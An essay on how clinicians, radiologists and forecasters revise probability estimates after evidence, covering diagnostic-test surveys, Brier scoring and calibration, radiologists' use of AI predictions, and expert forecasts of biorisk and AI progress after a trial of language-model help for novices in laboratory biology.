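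For the urine culture, respondents' error came almost entirely from their starting estimate. The patient was a 65-year-old man with foul-smelling urine but no pain or difficulty urinating. Before the test, respondents put his chance of infection at 20%, while the panel put it at 1% at most. Their median ratio was exactly right, so teaching them more about the test would not have helped.

I wouldn't make too much of that exact match, though, because the overall figure of 9.0 combines people who gave the culture too little weight with people who gave it too much. The median ratio was about 5 among residents (doctors still in training), 17 among fully qualified physicians and 27 among nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

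A ratio of 1.0 for the negative mammogram means that the typical respondent didn't change their estimate after seeing it. Someone who starts at 5% should fall to about 1% or less. At least a quarter of the residents gave a higher probability of cancer after the negative mammogram than before it. Staying at 5% is also incoherent for anyone who would go to 50% after a positive result, because the average of her two possible estimates, weighted by the chance of each result, would be more than the 5% she started with. Perhaps some respondents wrote "5%" to mean "unlikely" and saw no reason to change it when cancer became even less likely.

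For the positive mammogram and the chest X-ray, most of the error again came from the pre-test estimate. Morgan and colleagues conclude the same about the survey as a whole, and suggest that doctors may find it easier to improve their pre-test estimates than their use of Bayes' rule.

### Neglecting the base rate

Morgan and colleagues also asked about an imaginary disease that affects 1 person in 1,000. The test for it has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 95%. Of 1,000 people, the one with the disease tests positive, and so do about 50 of the other 999. A person who tests positive therefore has about a 2% chance of having the disease, but the median answer was 95%.

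This is the standard example of base-rate neglect. The positive result has a likelihood ratio of 1.00/0.05 = 20, so someone who started from 50% instead of 0.1% would arrive at 95%. But respondents also put the chance of disease after a negative result at 5%. The correct answer is zero whatever probability they started from, because the test never misses a case. Some of them probably thought the test was right 95% of the time, whether the result was positive or negative.

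*Musculoskeletal surgeons use mixed reasoning rather than pure Bayesian strategies*, a 2026 study, reports that many surgeons neglected base rates to varying degrees. In its example, a patient with a 5% chance of a broken scaphoid, a small wrist bone, has a CT scan with 85% sensitivity and 75% specificity. A positive scan raises the chance of a fracture to only about 15%. A surgeon who ignored the base rate and started from 50% would put the chance at 77%.

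Base-rate neglect could also explain the answers about the stress test. If respondents had ignored their own 10% estimate and started from 50%, the published ratio would have taken them to about 70%, which is the answer they gave. A high implied ratio can therefore mean either that people overrated the test or that they ignored their starting point. The same respondents' answers about a negative stress test are evidence against the second explanation. Their median ratio was 0.6, within the published range of 0.5–0.6, so they would have had to ignore the base rate only when the result was positive.

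Errors in the starting estimate and in the use of the result can also offset each other. *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses* compares the 553 practitioners with GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. For pneumonia, GPT-4's median estimate was 72% before the X-ray and 25% after a negative one. Applying the published ratio of 0.33 would have lowered the estimate only to 46%. The estimate started too high and then fell too far, which left it much closer to the panel's 10–19% than correct use of the X-ray would have.

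### How far to trust the comparison

The respondents considered both possible results for each imaginary patient, rather than reacting to a real result. They were told only that a test was positive or negative. A badly abnormal stress test is stronger evidence than a borderline one, so some respondents may have pictured a result that justified a ratio well above 2.7.

When starting estimates are high, small differences in the final answer change the ratio a lot. A respondent who begins at 80% and rounds her answer to 90% has an implied ratio of 2.25. If she says 95%, the ratio is 4.75, and if she says 99%, it is about 25. Morgan and colleagues acknowledge that the apparently accurate ratios for pneumonia and urinary infection may be an artefact of these high starting estimates.

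David Larson, who chaired the American College of Radiology's commission on quality and safety, raised a different objection in AuntMinnie's *Health practitioners overestimate likelihood of disease, study says*. He argued that the effect on treatment is what matters, and that the researchers hadn't asked about it. Doctors might overestimate a probability and then correct for this when deciding what to do.

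In the survey, 71% of respondents would have prescribed antibiotics after a positive urine culture, although the panel put the chance of infection at no more than 8.3%. By the threshold formula given earlier, prescribing them is justified only if the benefit of treating an infected patient is at least 11 times the harm of treating an uninfected one. After a positive stress test, 78% would have treated the patient for heart disease.

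Larson's argument works better for pneumonia. Nearly all respondents would have given antibiotics after a positive X-ray, and 73% would have done so after a negative one. The panel put the probability of pneumonia after a negative X-ray at 10–19%. If the right threshold for antibiotics is 10%, those 73% chose correctly despite believing the probability was about 50%. These are also only stated intentions, and Larson could reasonably reply that doctors might act differently with a real patient.

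### The Istanbul study

In *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*, Ataç, Küçükali and colleagues (2024) adapted the survey for 414 family physicians in Istanbul and interviewed them face to face. The table again shows median answers, with the researchers' evidence-based figures in brackets.

| Disease and test | Before | After a positive result | After a negative result |
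|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, mammogram | 10% (0.2–0.3%) | 50% (2.5–8.7%) | 10% (0%) |
| Cervical cancer, smear test | 5% (0.01%) | 50% (0.14%) | 5% (0.003%) |
| Bowel cancer, stool test | 5% (0.06%) | 40% (0.74%) | 5% (0.02%) |
| Pneumonia, chest X-ray | 20% (5%) | 85% (6.2%) | 10% (4.1%) |
| Urinary infection, urine test | 40% (0–1%) | 90% (0–8.3%) | 10% (0–0.11%) |
| COVID-19, PCR test | 80% (45–56%) | 99% (95%) | 50% (0.04%) |

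For all three cancers, the median after a negative result was the same as before the test. The American respondents' median had also stayed the same after a negative mammogram, so the pattern isn't limited to one country or one test. Physicians also gave the same median answers to the question about the imaginary disease, 95% and 5%.

Ataç and colleagues didn't calculate implied ratios, but the medians allow a rough estimate. For a positive stool test, the physicians' ratio is about 13, and the ratio based on the evidence is about 12. The physicians revised their estimates by almost the right amount but still overestimated the chance of cancer by a factor of 54, because their starting estimate was about 80 times too high. For a positive chest X-ray, their ratio is about 23, while the ratio based on the evidence is 1.3.

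That last comparison depends heavily on whose evidence is right. Morgan's panel put the chance of pneumonia before the X-ray at 25–42% and the likelihood ratio for a positive X-ray at 2.6. The Turkish researchers used 5% and figures that imply a ratio of 1.3. Their patient may have been less ill, but a doctor who said 20% could be judged to have overestimated fourfold in the Turkish study and underestimated in Morgan's.

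The figure of 0.04% for the probability of COVID-19 after a negative test looks doubtful. For the probability to fall that far from about 50%, PCR would have to miss at most about 5 infections in 10,000, which is hard to believe of swabs taken in ordinary practice. The physicians' answer of 50% may still be too high, but probably by much less than the table implies.

### Scoring both estimates

Where researchers later learn who had the disease, they can score each estimate directly instead of relying on published averages. The usual measure is the Brier score:

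Brier score = (estimate − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the patient had the disease and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. The score needs a reference standard, so it can't yet be used for questions such as whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

Squaring the error rewards honest estimates. A doctor who believes the probability is 30% gets the best average Brier score by saying 30%. With the unsquared distance between estimate and outcome, she would do best by saying 0%.

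If the woman with chest pain does not have heart disease, a respondent who said 10% before the stress test scores 0.10² = 0.01. After the false positive, he says 70% and scores 0.49. The test changed his estimate by 60 points and made it much less accurate. In a study that reported only the size of the change, this would count as a success for the test.

But a worse score in one patient doesn't prove that the doctor made a mistake. Here are the scores for 1,000 patients in the worked case, whose doctor starts at 30% and uses Bayes' rule correctly every time:

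| Patient | Number | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the disease, tests positive | 270 | 0.49 | 0.04 |
| No disease, tests negative | 630 | 0.09 | 0.002 |
| No disease, tests positive | 70 | 0.09 | 0.63 |
| Has the disease, tests negative | 30 | 0.49 | 0.91 |
| Average | 1,000 | 0.21 | 0.084 |

Her estimate moves away from the truth for 100 of the 1,000 patients, although she does nothing wrong. She can't know whether a patient who tests positive is one of the 270 or one of the 70, so 79% is the best estimate for all of them. Her average score over all 1,000 patients falls by more than half.

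By contrast, Morgan's panel estimated that only 2–11% of women like this one have heart disease after a positive stress test. If the true figure is 6%, respondents who say 70% will have an average squared error of 0.47, compared with 0.06 for those who ignored the test and stayed at 10%. Revising to 70% therefore makes estimates worse on average, not just in unlucky cases. Even revising by the published ratio would raise the average error slightly, to about 0.08, because it would move an estimate that was already too high from 10% to 21%.

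Judging someone's revisions therefore takes many cases. The careful doctor in the worked case needs about 18 patients before her expected improvement is twice its standard error. Showing that someone has moved by the *right* amount takes far more. A doctor who treats each result as if the ratio were 99 instead of 9 still improves her average score from 0.21 to 0.097, nearly as good as the careful doctor's 0.084. It would take about 200 patients for that gap to be twice its standard error. Augenblick and Rabin's test, which doesn't use a reference standard, would need about 700 to detect the same error.

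### Calibration

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. To check it, researchers collect, for example, all the cases in which a doctor put the probability of disease at about 80%, and see whether about 80% of those patients had the disease. They should do this separately for the pre-test and post-test estimates.

Calibration accounts for part of the Brier score. If f is the share of patients who had the disease among those given a particular estimate, their average score is:

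(estimate − f)² + f(1 − f)

The first term is the calibration error. The second is the uncertainty that remains within the group, which the doctor couldn't reduce by giving the whole group a different probability. The doctor who overreacts gives a 98% probability of disease after a positive result, when 79% of those patients have it. After a negative result she gives 0.4%, when 4.5% have it. Averaged over all her patients, her calibration error is 0.012, which is the whole difference between her score and the careful doctor's.

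If a doctor's pre-test estimates are badly calibrated, she is starting from the wrong probabilities. If they are well calibrated but her post-test estimates aren't, she is misusing the result. However, good calibration alone doesn't show that she learned from the test, because a doctor who estimates 30% for every patient in the worked case, both before and after the test, is perfectly calibrated.

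### Radiologists with an AI prediction

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had a reference standard for every patient. They asked 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients and to mark the probability of each abnormality on a slider. Sometimes the radiologists also saw the patient's clinical history, probabilities from an AI system trained on about 224,000 X-rays, or both.

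Most of the radiologists saw each patient only once. Another 33 read every X-ray under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so they would forget their earlier answers. A further 35 gave an estimate without the AI prediction and later gave another with it, as in an ordinary before-and-after study. The results were similar in all three groups.

Few chest abnormalities have a definitive test, so for the reference standard the researchers asked five experienced chest specialists to estimate the probability of each abnormality. They counted an abnormality as present if the average estimate was above 50%.

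With only the X-ray, the radiologists' estimates differed from the AI's by an average of 21 percentage points. Seeing the AI's prediction reduced this gap to 17 points, so they took it into account. But their estimates' average distance from the reference standard was 22.6 points without the AI and 22.9 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Seeing the clinical history brought their estimates about 1 point closer to the reference standard.

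This is surprising because the AI was better than 78% of the radiologists at telling abnormal X-rays from normal ones. Radiologists improved when the AI confidently predicted that an abnormality was absent and got worse when its prediction was uncertain, and these gains and losses cancelled out in the average.

To explain this, the researchers fitted a version of Bayes' rule with adjustable weights:

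log(post-test odds) = 0.26 × log(AI's likelihood ratio) + 0.88 × log(pre-test odds)

With correct updating, both weights would be 1. A weight of 0.26 means that radiologists treated a likelihood ratio of 9 as if it were about 1.8. Someone who started at 30% would end at 46% instead of 79%.

If the radiologists had only underreacted to the AI, they would still have done better with it than without it, because their estimates would have moved in the right direction. But they also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose about 15% of patients have an abnormality, a radiologist is 80% sure that this patient does, and the AI's estimate is 30%. Because 30% is higher than 15%, she treats it as mild evidence for the abnormality and raises her estimate. But if the AI's estimate is usually 70% for X-rays that look this suspicious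 to her, 30% is evidence against the abnormality, and she should have lowered her estimate.

The researchers estimated that radiologists who made this mistake would move in the wrong direction in 22.5% of cases. In those cases, the AI moved radiologists' estimates about 4 points further from the reference standard. In another 25%, where they would be expected to move in the right direction but not too far, the AI brought their estimates 9.5 points closer. In the rest, where they risked moving too far, their estimates ended up about 3 points further away.

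Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy by plain distance from the correct answer, which can reward exaggerated confidence, though they used squared error to calculate bonuses for some participants. Their main result doesn't seem to depend on this choice, because the AI's average effect was still about zero after they recalibrated each radiologist's answers to match how often the abnormalities occurred. Recalibration itself cut the average distance from 22.6 to 18.7 points, far more than the AI did, although some of that gain may come from testing the correction on the same data used to fit it.

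The choice of reference standard makes more difference. When the researchers used the specialists' average probability instead of turning it into a yes or no, AI help raised accuracy by 0.6 points. When they used the verdicts of other participants who had seen only the X-rays, it lowered accuracy by 1.9 points. By that standard, the AI was better than only 48% of the radiologists. AI help had no large benefit under any of these alternatives, but the claim that the AI outperformed most radiologists is less secure.

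About 48% of the radiologists did better with the AI than without it, but it is hard to predict which ones will. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, found that years of experience, subspecialty and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict who would benefit. Agarwal and colleagues (2026) report a more promising predictor in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*. They report that radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy gain more.

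Radiologists may also change how they use AI as they get to know it. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced software that looks for blood clots in the lungs. At first they rejected 30% of the clots it flagged, and by the second year only 12%. They may have learned how reliable the software was or started checking it less carefully, and we can't tell which from agreement rates. When radiologists diagnosed a clot that the software had not flagged, a radiologist and the software both found no clot in 54% of follow-up scans within 30 days. That might mean the software was right the first time, but treatment could also have dissolved the clot.

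## Forecasters' risk estimates before and after a trial of AI help in biology

The Forecasting Research Institute has run something close to a before-and-after study of an AI evaluation. It asked 77 people to estimate the probability of a large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028. Three months later, 65 of them answered again, after they had learned the result of a trial of AI help in laboratory biology. The respondents had also predicted the trial's result, so we can compare how much the result surprised them with how much they changed their risk estimates.

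### The trial

For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people from the Boston area with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without language models (the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT). The other 77 could also use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that companies add to block dangerous questions.

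Participants worked alone for 39 sessions of four hours each. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no protocols, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Three "core" tasks represented the main steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing virus particles. The researchers chose a relatively safe virus that can't reproduce by itself. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

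Five of the 76 people without models completed all three core tasks (6.6%), as did four of the 77 people with models (5.2%). Two more successes would have put the second group ahead, so I wouldn't draw any conclusion from the order. The models may have helped a little. Among people who had them, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others. When Hong and colleagues pooled the evidence from all five tasks in the trial, they estimated that people with models were about 1.3 times as likely to complete the core tasks. The 95% range around that estimate is 0.69 to 2.35, so the models could have lowered the success rate or more than doubled it.

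The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Because so few people succeeded in either group, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

### What respondents had predicted

Active Site, the non-profit that organised the trial, approached the Forecasting Research Institute in August 2025 to collect predictions before the results were in. Parry, Williams and colleagues describe the two surveys that followed in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The 77 respondents were 17 virologists, 30 biosecurity experts and 30 superforecasters (generalists with a record of accurate forecasts). The table gives their median predictions of the share of participants who would complete the core tasks.

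| | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians were between those of the other two groups. The groups are small, and Parry and colleagues warn that the differences between them are noisy.

If 27% of novices could have completed the tasks with models, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been less than one in a million, so the typical respondent was badly wrong about how many would succeed. It is less clear how wrong respondents were about *uplift*, the increase in what people can do when they have access to AI. The median forecasts imply an uplift of 15 percentage points, whereas the actual difference was −1.4, with a 95% interval of very roughly −10 to +7. As a ratio, the forecasts imply that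 models would multiply the success rate by 2.25, which is within the trial's 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62.

The virologists do surprisingly well on the second measure. They had the least accurate forecasts of the success rates, but their medians imply a ratio of only 1.33, almost the same as the pooled estimate of 1.3. (A ratio of two medians isn't the same as the median of each person's ratio, so this comparison is approximate.)

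### Who changed their estimates

The event whose probability respondents estimated was an outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does at least $1 trillion of damage, and that people cause either deliberately or by accident. Here is what happened to the estimates of those who answered both surveys:

| | Lowered | Kept | Raised | Median before | Median after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
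| All 65 | 26 | 30 | 9 | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| The 15 who had predicted the trial best | 6 | 8 | 1 | 0.18% | 0.10% |

The group's median risk estimate fell by a third, but the median change in individual respondents' estimates was zero. Readers who saw only the group medians might wrongly conclude that the typical respondent had become a third less worried.

The drop in the median from 0.3% to 0.2% implies a likelihood ratio of about 0.67, though this doesn't describe any particular forecaster. Because the medians are rounded, the first could be from 0.25% to 0.35% and the second from 0.15% to 0.25%, so the ratio could be anywhere from 0.43 to almost 1.

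The comparison should include only the 65 people who answered both surveys. Parry and colleagues give 0.3% as the starting median in most of their post, but they explain in a footnote that this is the median for those 65 and that the median for all 77 was 0.2%. Comparing the whole first survey with the whole second one would therefore give 0.2% both times and wrongly suggest that nothing had changed. The 12 people who dropped out probably tended to give lower estimates than the rest, although with figures this small the difference could be mostly rounding.

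### Other explanations for the fall

Of the 35 people who changed their estimates, 26 lowered them. If each had been equally likely to raise or lower their estimate, 26 or more would have lowered it only about 3 times in 1,000, so carelessness is a poor explanation for the fall. But this calculation assumes that the 35 people changed their estimates independently, and they didn't, because the institute had shown them each other's forecasts as well as the trial's result.

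People often move towards the middle when they learn that others disagree with them. The respondents' estimates were far apart in the first survey, with a quarter at or below 0.005% and a quarter at or above 1%, a 200-fold gap. The range was much narrower in the second survey, and Parry and colleagues suggest that both the trial result and the shared forecasts contributed.

Convergence doesn't necessarily move a group's median, but it might have here. If respondents saw a summary of all 77 first-round forecasts, its median would have been 0.2%, the same as the final median of the 65. The group's median could therefore have moved to 0.2% even if respondents learned nothing from the trial.

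The answers of the 15 people who best predicted the result fit this explanation slightly better than the idea that surprise drove the changes. The result should have surprised them least, yet 40% lowered their estimates, the same share as among the other 50. Fifteen people are too few to settle the matter, and even they may have been surprised, since their predictions were only closer to the result than the others' were.

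Other events in the three months between surveys could have made the trial result's effect on respondents' estimates look smaller or larger than it was. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, counted four new leading models released during the eight weeks it ran, and companies kept releasing them afterwards. A respondent who raised her estimate because of a new model and lowered it because of the trial might have given the same answer twice, and the recorded change would then understate the result's effect.

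No comparison group answered again without learning the result, so we can't subtract these influences. With little extra work, the institute could at least have separated the effect of the result from that of the shared forecasts. It could have asked for one estimate after disclosing the trial's result and another after disclosing the forecasts, or shown the forecasts to a random half of respondents.

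### Why a large surprise can justify a small revision

It may seem odd that people could be so wrong about the trial and then hardly change their estimates of an outbreak. Bayes' rule shows why this can be reasonable:

P(outbreak | result) / P(outbreak) = P(result | outbreak) / P(result)

How surprising the result is depends only on P(result), but how far the estimate should change depends on how much less likely the result would be if an outbreak were coming. Suppose a respondent thought there was a 5% chance that so few people with models would succeed, and a 4% chance if there were going to be an outbreak in 2028. The result should surprise her, but it should multiply her estimate by only 4/5, from 0.3% to 0.24%. If she had put the two chances at 0.05% and 0.04%, she would have thought the result a hundred times less likely, and so found it more surprising, but the revision would have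 been the same.

It is reasonable for the two chances to be close, because an outbreak can start in ways that don't involve novices using AI. The survey's definition includes accidental leaks from laboratories, and trained scientists can also cause an outbreak on purpose. A respondent might divide her 0.3% into 0.25% for these other causes and 0.05% for novices with AI. If the trial persuades her to cut the second figure by four-fifths, her total falls only to 0.26%. Revising that figure alone could bring her total down to 0.2% only if she had originally attributed at least a third of the risk to novices with AI.

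This sum leaves out the result for novices *without* models, who did worse than most respondents had expected. That is a reason to worry less about unaided novices too, so respondents who had thought that many beginners could do this work with the internet alone could reasonably revise their estimates more.

The trial also tested models from mid-2025, while the forecasting question was about 2028. Even a novice who completed all the core tasks would have been far from able to cause an outbreak. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate, partly simplified tasks. They caution that success in the trial doesn't establish that someone could set up a laboratory or complete a whole project.

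The respondents seem to have reasoned this way. Parry and colleagues report that estimates of outbreak risk fell much less than forecasts of novices' ability to complete the full process of making a virus, which was much closer to what the trial tested. Even when the respondents imagined a later trial in which models made success five times as likely, their median outbreak estimate only about doubled.

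None of this proves that a fall from 0.3% to 0.2% was the right amount, and waiting until the end of 2028 will hardly help. If there is no outbreak, the two forecasts will have been almost equally accurate, since they imply a 99.7% and a 99.8% chance of that outcome. The starting figure at least isn't unique to this group. The median expert in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a 2025 survey, also put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%.

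### Righetti's assessment

In a personal post for METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, Righetti gives two reasons for calling the result very informative. The first is that it surprised most experts and superforecasters and caused several people to revise their risk estimates "somewhat downwards", which he considers helpful for decision making. "Several" is a fair, even modest, description of 26 people out of 65, but for the reasons above, the surveys can't establish that the result caused the revisions.

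Righetti's second reason is that the trial established a baseline for what novices can do, which experts had disagreed about. The virologists' median forecast for people with only the internet was 30%, and the superforecasters' was 8%. This disagreement would have affected how each group interpreted any later result, even though it had nothing to do with AI. He argues that if a future trial finds an uplift of 15 percentage points, the baseline will help people better understand what that means for biosecurity.

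I find the second reason more convincing because it doesn't depend on why the survey answers changed. It would be a reason to run the trial even if all 65 respondents had kept their original estimates.

Righetti also notes that the trial directly addressed only one threat, a novice who uses AI to do laboratory work. It didn't test whether AI could help a team of experts design something new, and he thinks trials of that kind will be much harder to run. It is also unclear whether trials overestimate or underestimate what happens outside them. Participants may have been slow to learn how to use the models (40% of those who had them never uploaded an image), and other companies may take months to build tools that make a model more useful. He would treat randomised trials as perhaps "first among equals", with policymakers still considering other evidence.

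Trials like this are also hard to fit in before a release. A company may have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, but this trial took eight weeks to run and more than a year of work by a team of four. Righetti proposes running trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker tests that companies use on each new model are still a good guide. He accepts that this works only if a company can tighten its safeguards after release. A developer that has published a model for anyone to download can't withdraw it when the trial result arrives six months later.

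The trial cost $1.9 million, which is between the estimated costs of the well-known biology benchmarks Righetti compares it with ($0.4 million and $2.9 million). The surveys presumably added little to the trial's cost. Righetti says the recorded predictions were a very useful reference point. Without them, experts could have looked at the low success rates and said they had expected them.

### Later evidence

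Active Site describes the result as a snapshot of mid-2025 and says it is committed to repeating the trial. As of early November 2026, neither a repeat nor a third survey of the same respondents seems to have appeared.

In the second survey, respondents predicted the results of a repeat trial. Their median forecast for the group with models was 7% in 2026, rising to 11% by 2030. Half of the forecasts for 2026 were between 6% and 7.5%, just above the 5.2% that respondents had been told about. They seem to have expected another year of progress in AI to make very little difference.

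That forecast looks less reliable since a team at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND, a research institute, studied participants' conversations with the models. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) report that models often gave wrong advice about a step that participants could do entirely on a computer. Some participants whom the original study had counted as completing that step went on to use the wrong materials. Part of the low success rate may therefore be due to the models' mistakes rather than the participants' clumsiness. The 2026 models that the team examined no longer made several of those mistakes.

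How far respondents should have lowered their estimates depends on why the novices failed. If they failed mainly because laboratory work takes practice, better advice will help only slowly, and the result is reassuring about 2028. If they failed partly because the models gave wrong advice, the obstacle may already be shrinking. The success rates are consistent with both explanations. Respondents in the second survey knew the rates but couldn't have known about an analysis published much later, and some might now want to reverse part of their revision.

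The analysis isn't a new trial, though, and it can't show how many participants would have succeeded with better advice. People who had chosen the right materials could still have failed in the lab work.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a much smaller test of a newer model. Novices had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, using either an early version of the company's Beam model or a competing model, Kimi K3. They did no laboratory work. The company concludes that neither model offers material help, but it also reports a small sample and a significant outlier, so the trial is weak evidence that the models don't help. It says its own laboratory trials are at an early stage. Even a well-run planning study couldn't show whether the forecast of 7% was right, because it doesn't test whether participants can carry out the laboratory work.

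### Forecasts that respond to many results at once

In the outbreak surveys, at least, only one main result came between the first answer and the second, while other records of changing opinion about AI span dozens of results. Since the summer of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a monthly survey of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, industry leaders, superforecasters and members of the public. In its first survey, the panel predicted how much AI will have affected society by 2040, using a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10.

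The panel answered the same question again in April and May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives results for the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times:

| | Average level, 2025 | Average level, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |

Of these people, 74% stayed within one point of their first answer, 15% rose by more than a point, and 11% fell by more than a point. One point is the difference between credit cards and electricity, so someone could stay within it and still have changed her mind a good deal. The most common choice among superforecasters went from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century".

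The panel kept the question the same and linked each person's answers, as a before-and-after study requires. But nine months passed, and respondents could have been reacting to new models, news about jobs, their own use of AI or each other. The averages show the combined effect of all of these, so we can't use them to determine whether any one evaluation contributed.

One important result arrived while the second survey was open. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model can complete at a given success rate, where length is the time a human expert would need. When the survey began on 20 April, the longest horizon at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted that it would reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a new Anthropic model. Only people who answered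 in the last three days could have known this. A difference between their answers and the earlier ones might not be due to the new result, though, because people who answer a survey at the last minute may differ from those who answer promptly. Asking a random selection of the early respondents again on 9 May would have measured the result's effect better.

The AI Futures Project, a small group that forecasts AI progress, regularly updates its predictions. It predicts, for example, when AI will become an "automated coder", meaning that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In an update later in 2026, the group said that its timelines had become slightly shorter since the spring. It had new data, but it had also changed its forecasting model. The earlier model relied on METR's time horizons, and the new one also uses the leading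 AI company's revenue and *coding uplift*, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI.

The simplest version of the uplift method shows how data and assumptions get mixed together. It assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially, so the wait for an automated coder is:

doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1)]

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, put current uplift at 2, the uplift needed at 20, and the doubling time at 5 months. The table shows how the answer changes with two other figures the group discussed. The doubling time of 3.5 months comes from surveys of Anthropic's employees, corrected for an unusually capable model. The uplift of 32 comes from the group's fuller model.

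| Doubling time | Uplift needed | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 20 | 21 months |
| 3.5 months | 20 | 15 months |
| 5 months | 32 | 25 months |
| 3.5 months | 32 | 17 months |

A forecaster who went from the first row to the last would shorten their predicted wait by 4 months. The survey evidence alone would have shortened it by 6 months, and the higher requirement alone would have lengthened it by nearly 4. These effects don't sum to the total change because the doubling time multiplies everything else. Someone who saw only the two dates would underestimate how strongly the forecaster had reacted to the survey.

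The group also clarified that its forecasts now assume AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible. Previously, it was unclear whether forecasters should allow for governments slowing that progress. A forecaster who had allowed for this could now give an earlier date without having learned anything about AI.

The group recorded the effect of a single piece of evidence in only one case. An unpublished evaluation by another organisation suggested that AI was getting better at judging which research is worth doing. Eli Lifland, another of the forecasters, raised his estimate of how fast this ability improves from 2.1 to 2.3 on the model's scale. Kokotajlo left his at 3 because it was already higher than his colleagues' estimates. The group's overall dates combine this input with all the other changes, so they don't show its separate effect.

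## Risk estimates conditional on AI results not yet known

A before-and-after study has to wait for a result. Researchers can avoid the wait by describing a possible future result and asking respondents for a *conditional estimate*, the probability they would give if that were the result. The 553 American practitioners who answered questions about imaginary patients gave conditional estimates.

The method suits AI evaluations, which can be slow and expensive. Researchers can compare a dozen possible evaluations before anyone pays for one, or ask about AI systems that companies haven't built. But respondents have to predict how they will react to the results, and they may be wrong.

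As shown earlier, a coherent respondent's conditional estimates must also average out to her current estimate when each is weighted by how likely she thinks the corresponding result is.

Suppose someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25%. She thinks there is a 20% chance of some reassuring event by 2030, and would lower her estimate to 6.2% if it happened. If it doesn't happen, her estimate has to be (25% − 0.2 × 6.2%) / 0.8, or 29.7%.

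The example comes from *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a Forecasting Research Institute study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. They asked respondents for the overall risk, the chance of the event and the risk if it occurs, then calculated the risk if it doesn't. This shortens the survey, but it can hide careless answers, because the calculated figure always makes the four numbers consistent. Only extreme mistakes are obvious. For example, someone who says 25% overall, an 80% chance of the event and 35% if it occurs would need an estimate of −15% if it doesn't.

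### Value of information

An event can matter to a person's estimate because it would change the estimate a lot or because it is likely to happen. The institute combines size and likelihood in a measure it calls *value of information*, the average size of the change the person expects. It measures each change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, introduced earlier as the measure of movement that goes with entropy.

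For the person who starts at 25%, the calculation goes like this:

| | Chance | New estimate | Divergence | Chance × divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event occurs | 20% | 6.2% | 0.178 bits | 0.0356 |
| Event does not occur | 80% | 29.7% | 0.0082 bits | 0.0065 |
| Value of information | | | | 0.042 bits |

The most informative event possible would make her certain whether the catastrophe will happen. Its value is the entropy of her current estimate, which is 0.81 bits at 25%. The event in the example is therefore worth about 5% of the maximum. (Rosenberg and colleagues use base-10 logarithms, which change the units but not the percentage.) The medical test in the worked case is worth about 52% of the maximum for a doctor who starts at 30%.

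Dividing by the maximum allows a comparison between people who start out more and less certain. The institute's second example is someone who starts at 1%, gives an event a 20% chance, and would move to 3.37% if it occurred and 0.41% if it didn't. The event's value is 9.5% of her maximum, so by this standard it is nearly twice as informative as the event in the first example. But she expects to move by only about 1 percentage point on average, while the person who started at 25% expects to move by about 7.5.

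The name "value of information" can mislead. In decision analysis, it usually means how much better a decision turns out, on average, when the decision-maker has the information, but the institute's measure doesn't involve a decision. One sceptic in the study argued that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policy response. Evidence that moved this person from 1% to 25% would score high on the institute's measure but have no value for choosing a policy.

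### Sceptics, the concerned and METR

Rosenberg and colleagues used the measure in April and May 2023 to study a disagreement about AI risk. They recruited 11 people concerned about AI, all experts in the subject, and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. For eight weeks the two groups read, argued and forecast. They also looked for *cruxes*, events that would change their estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse with no recovery. The sceptics' median estimate went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%.

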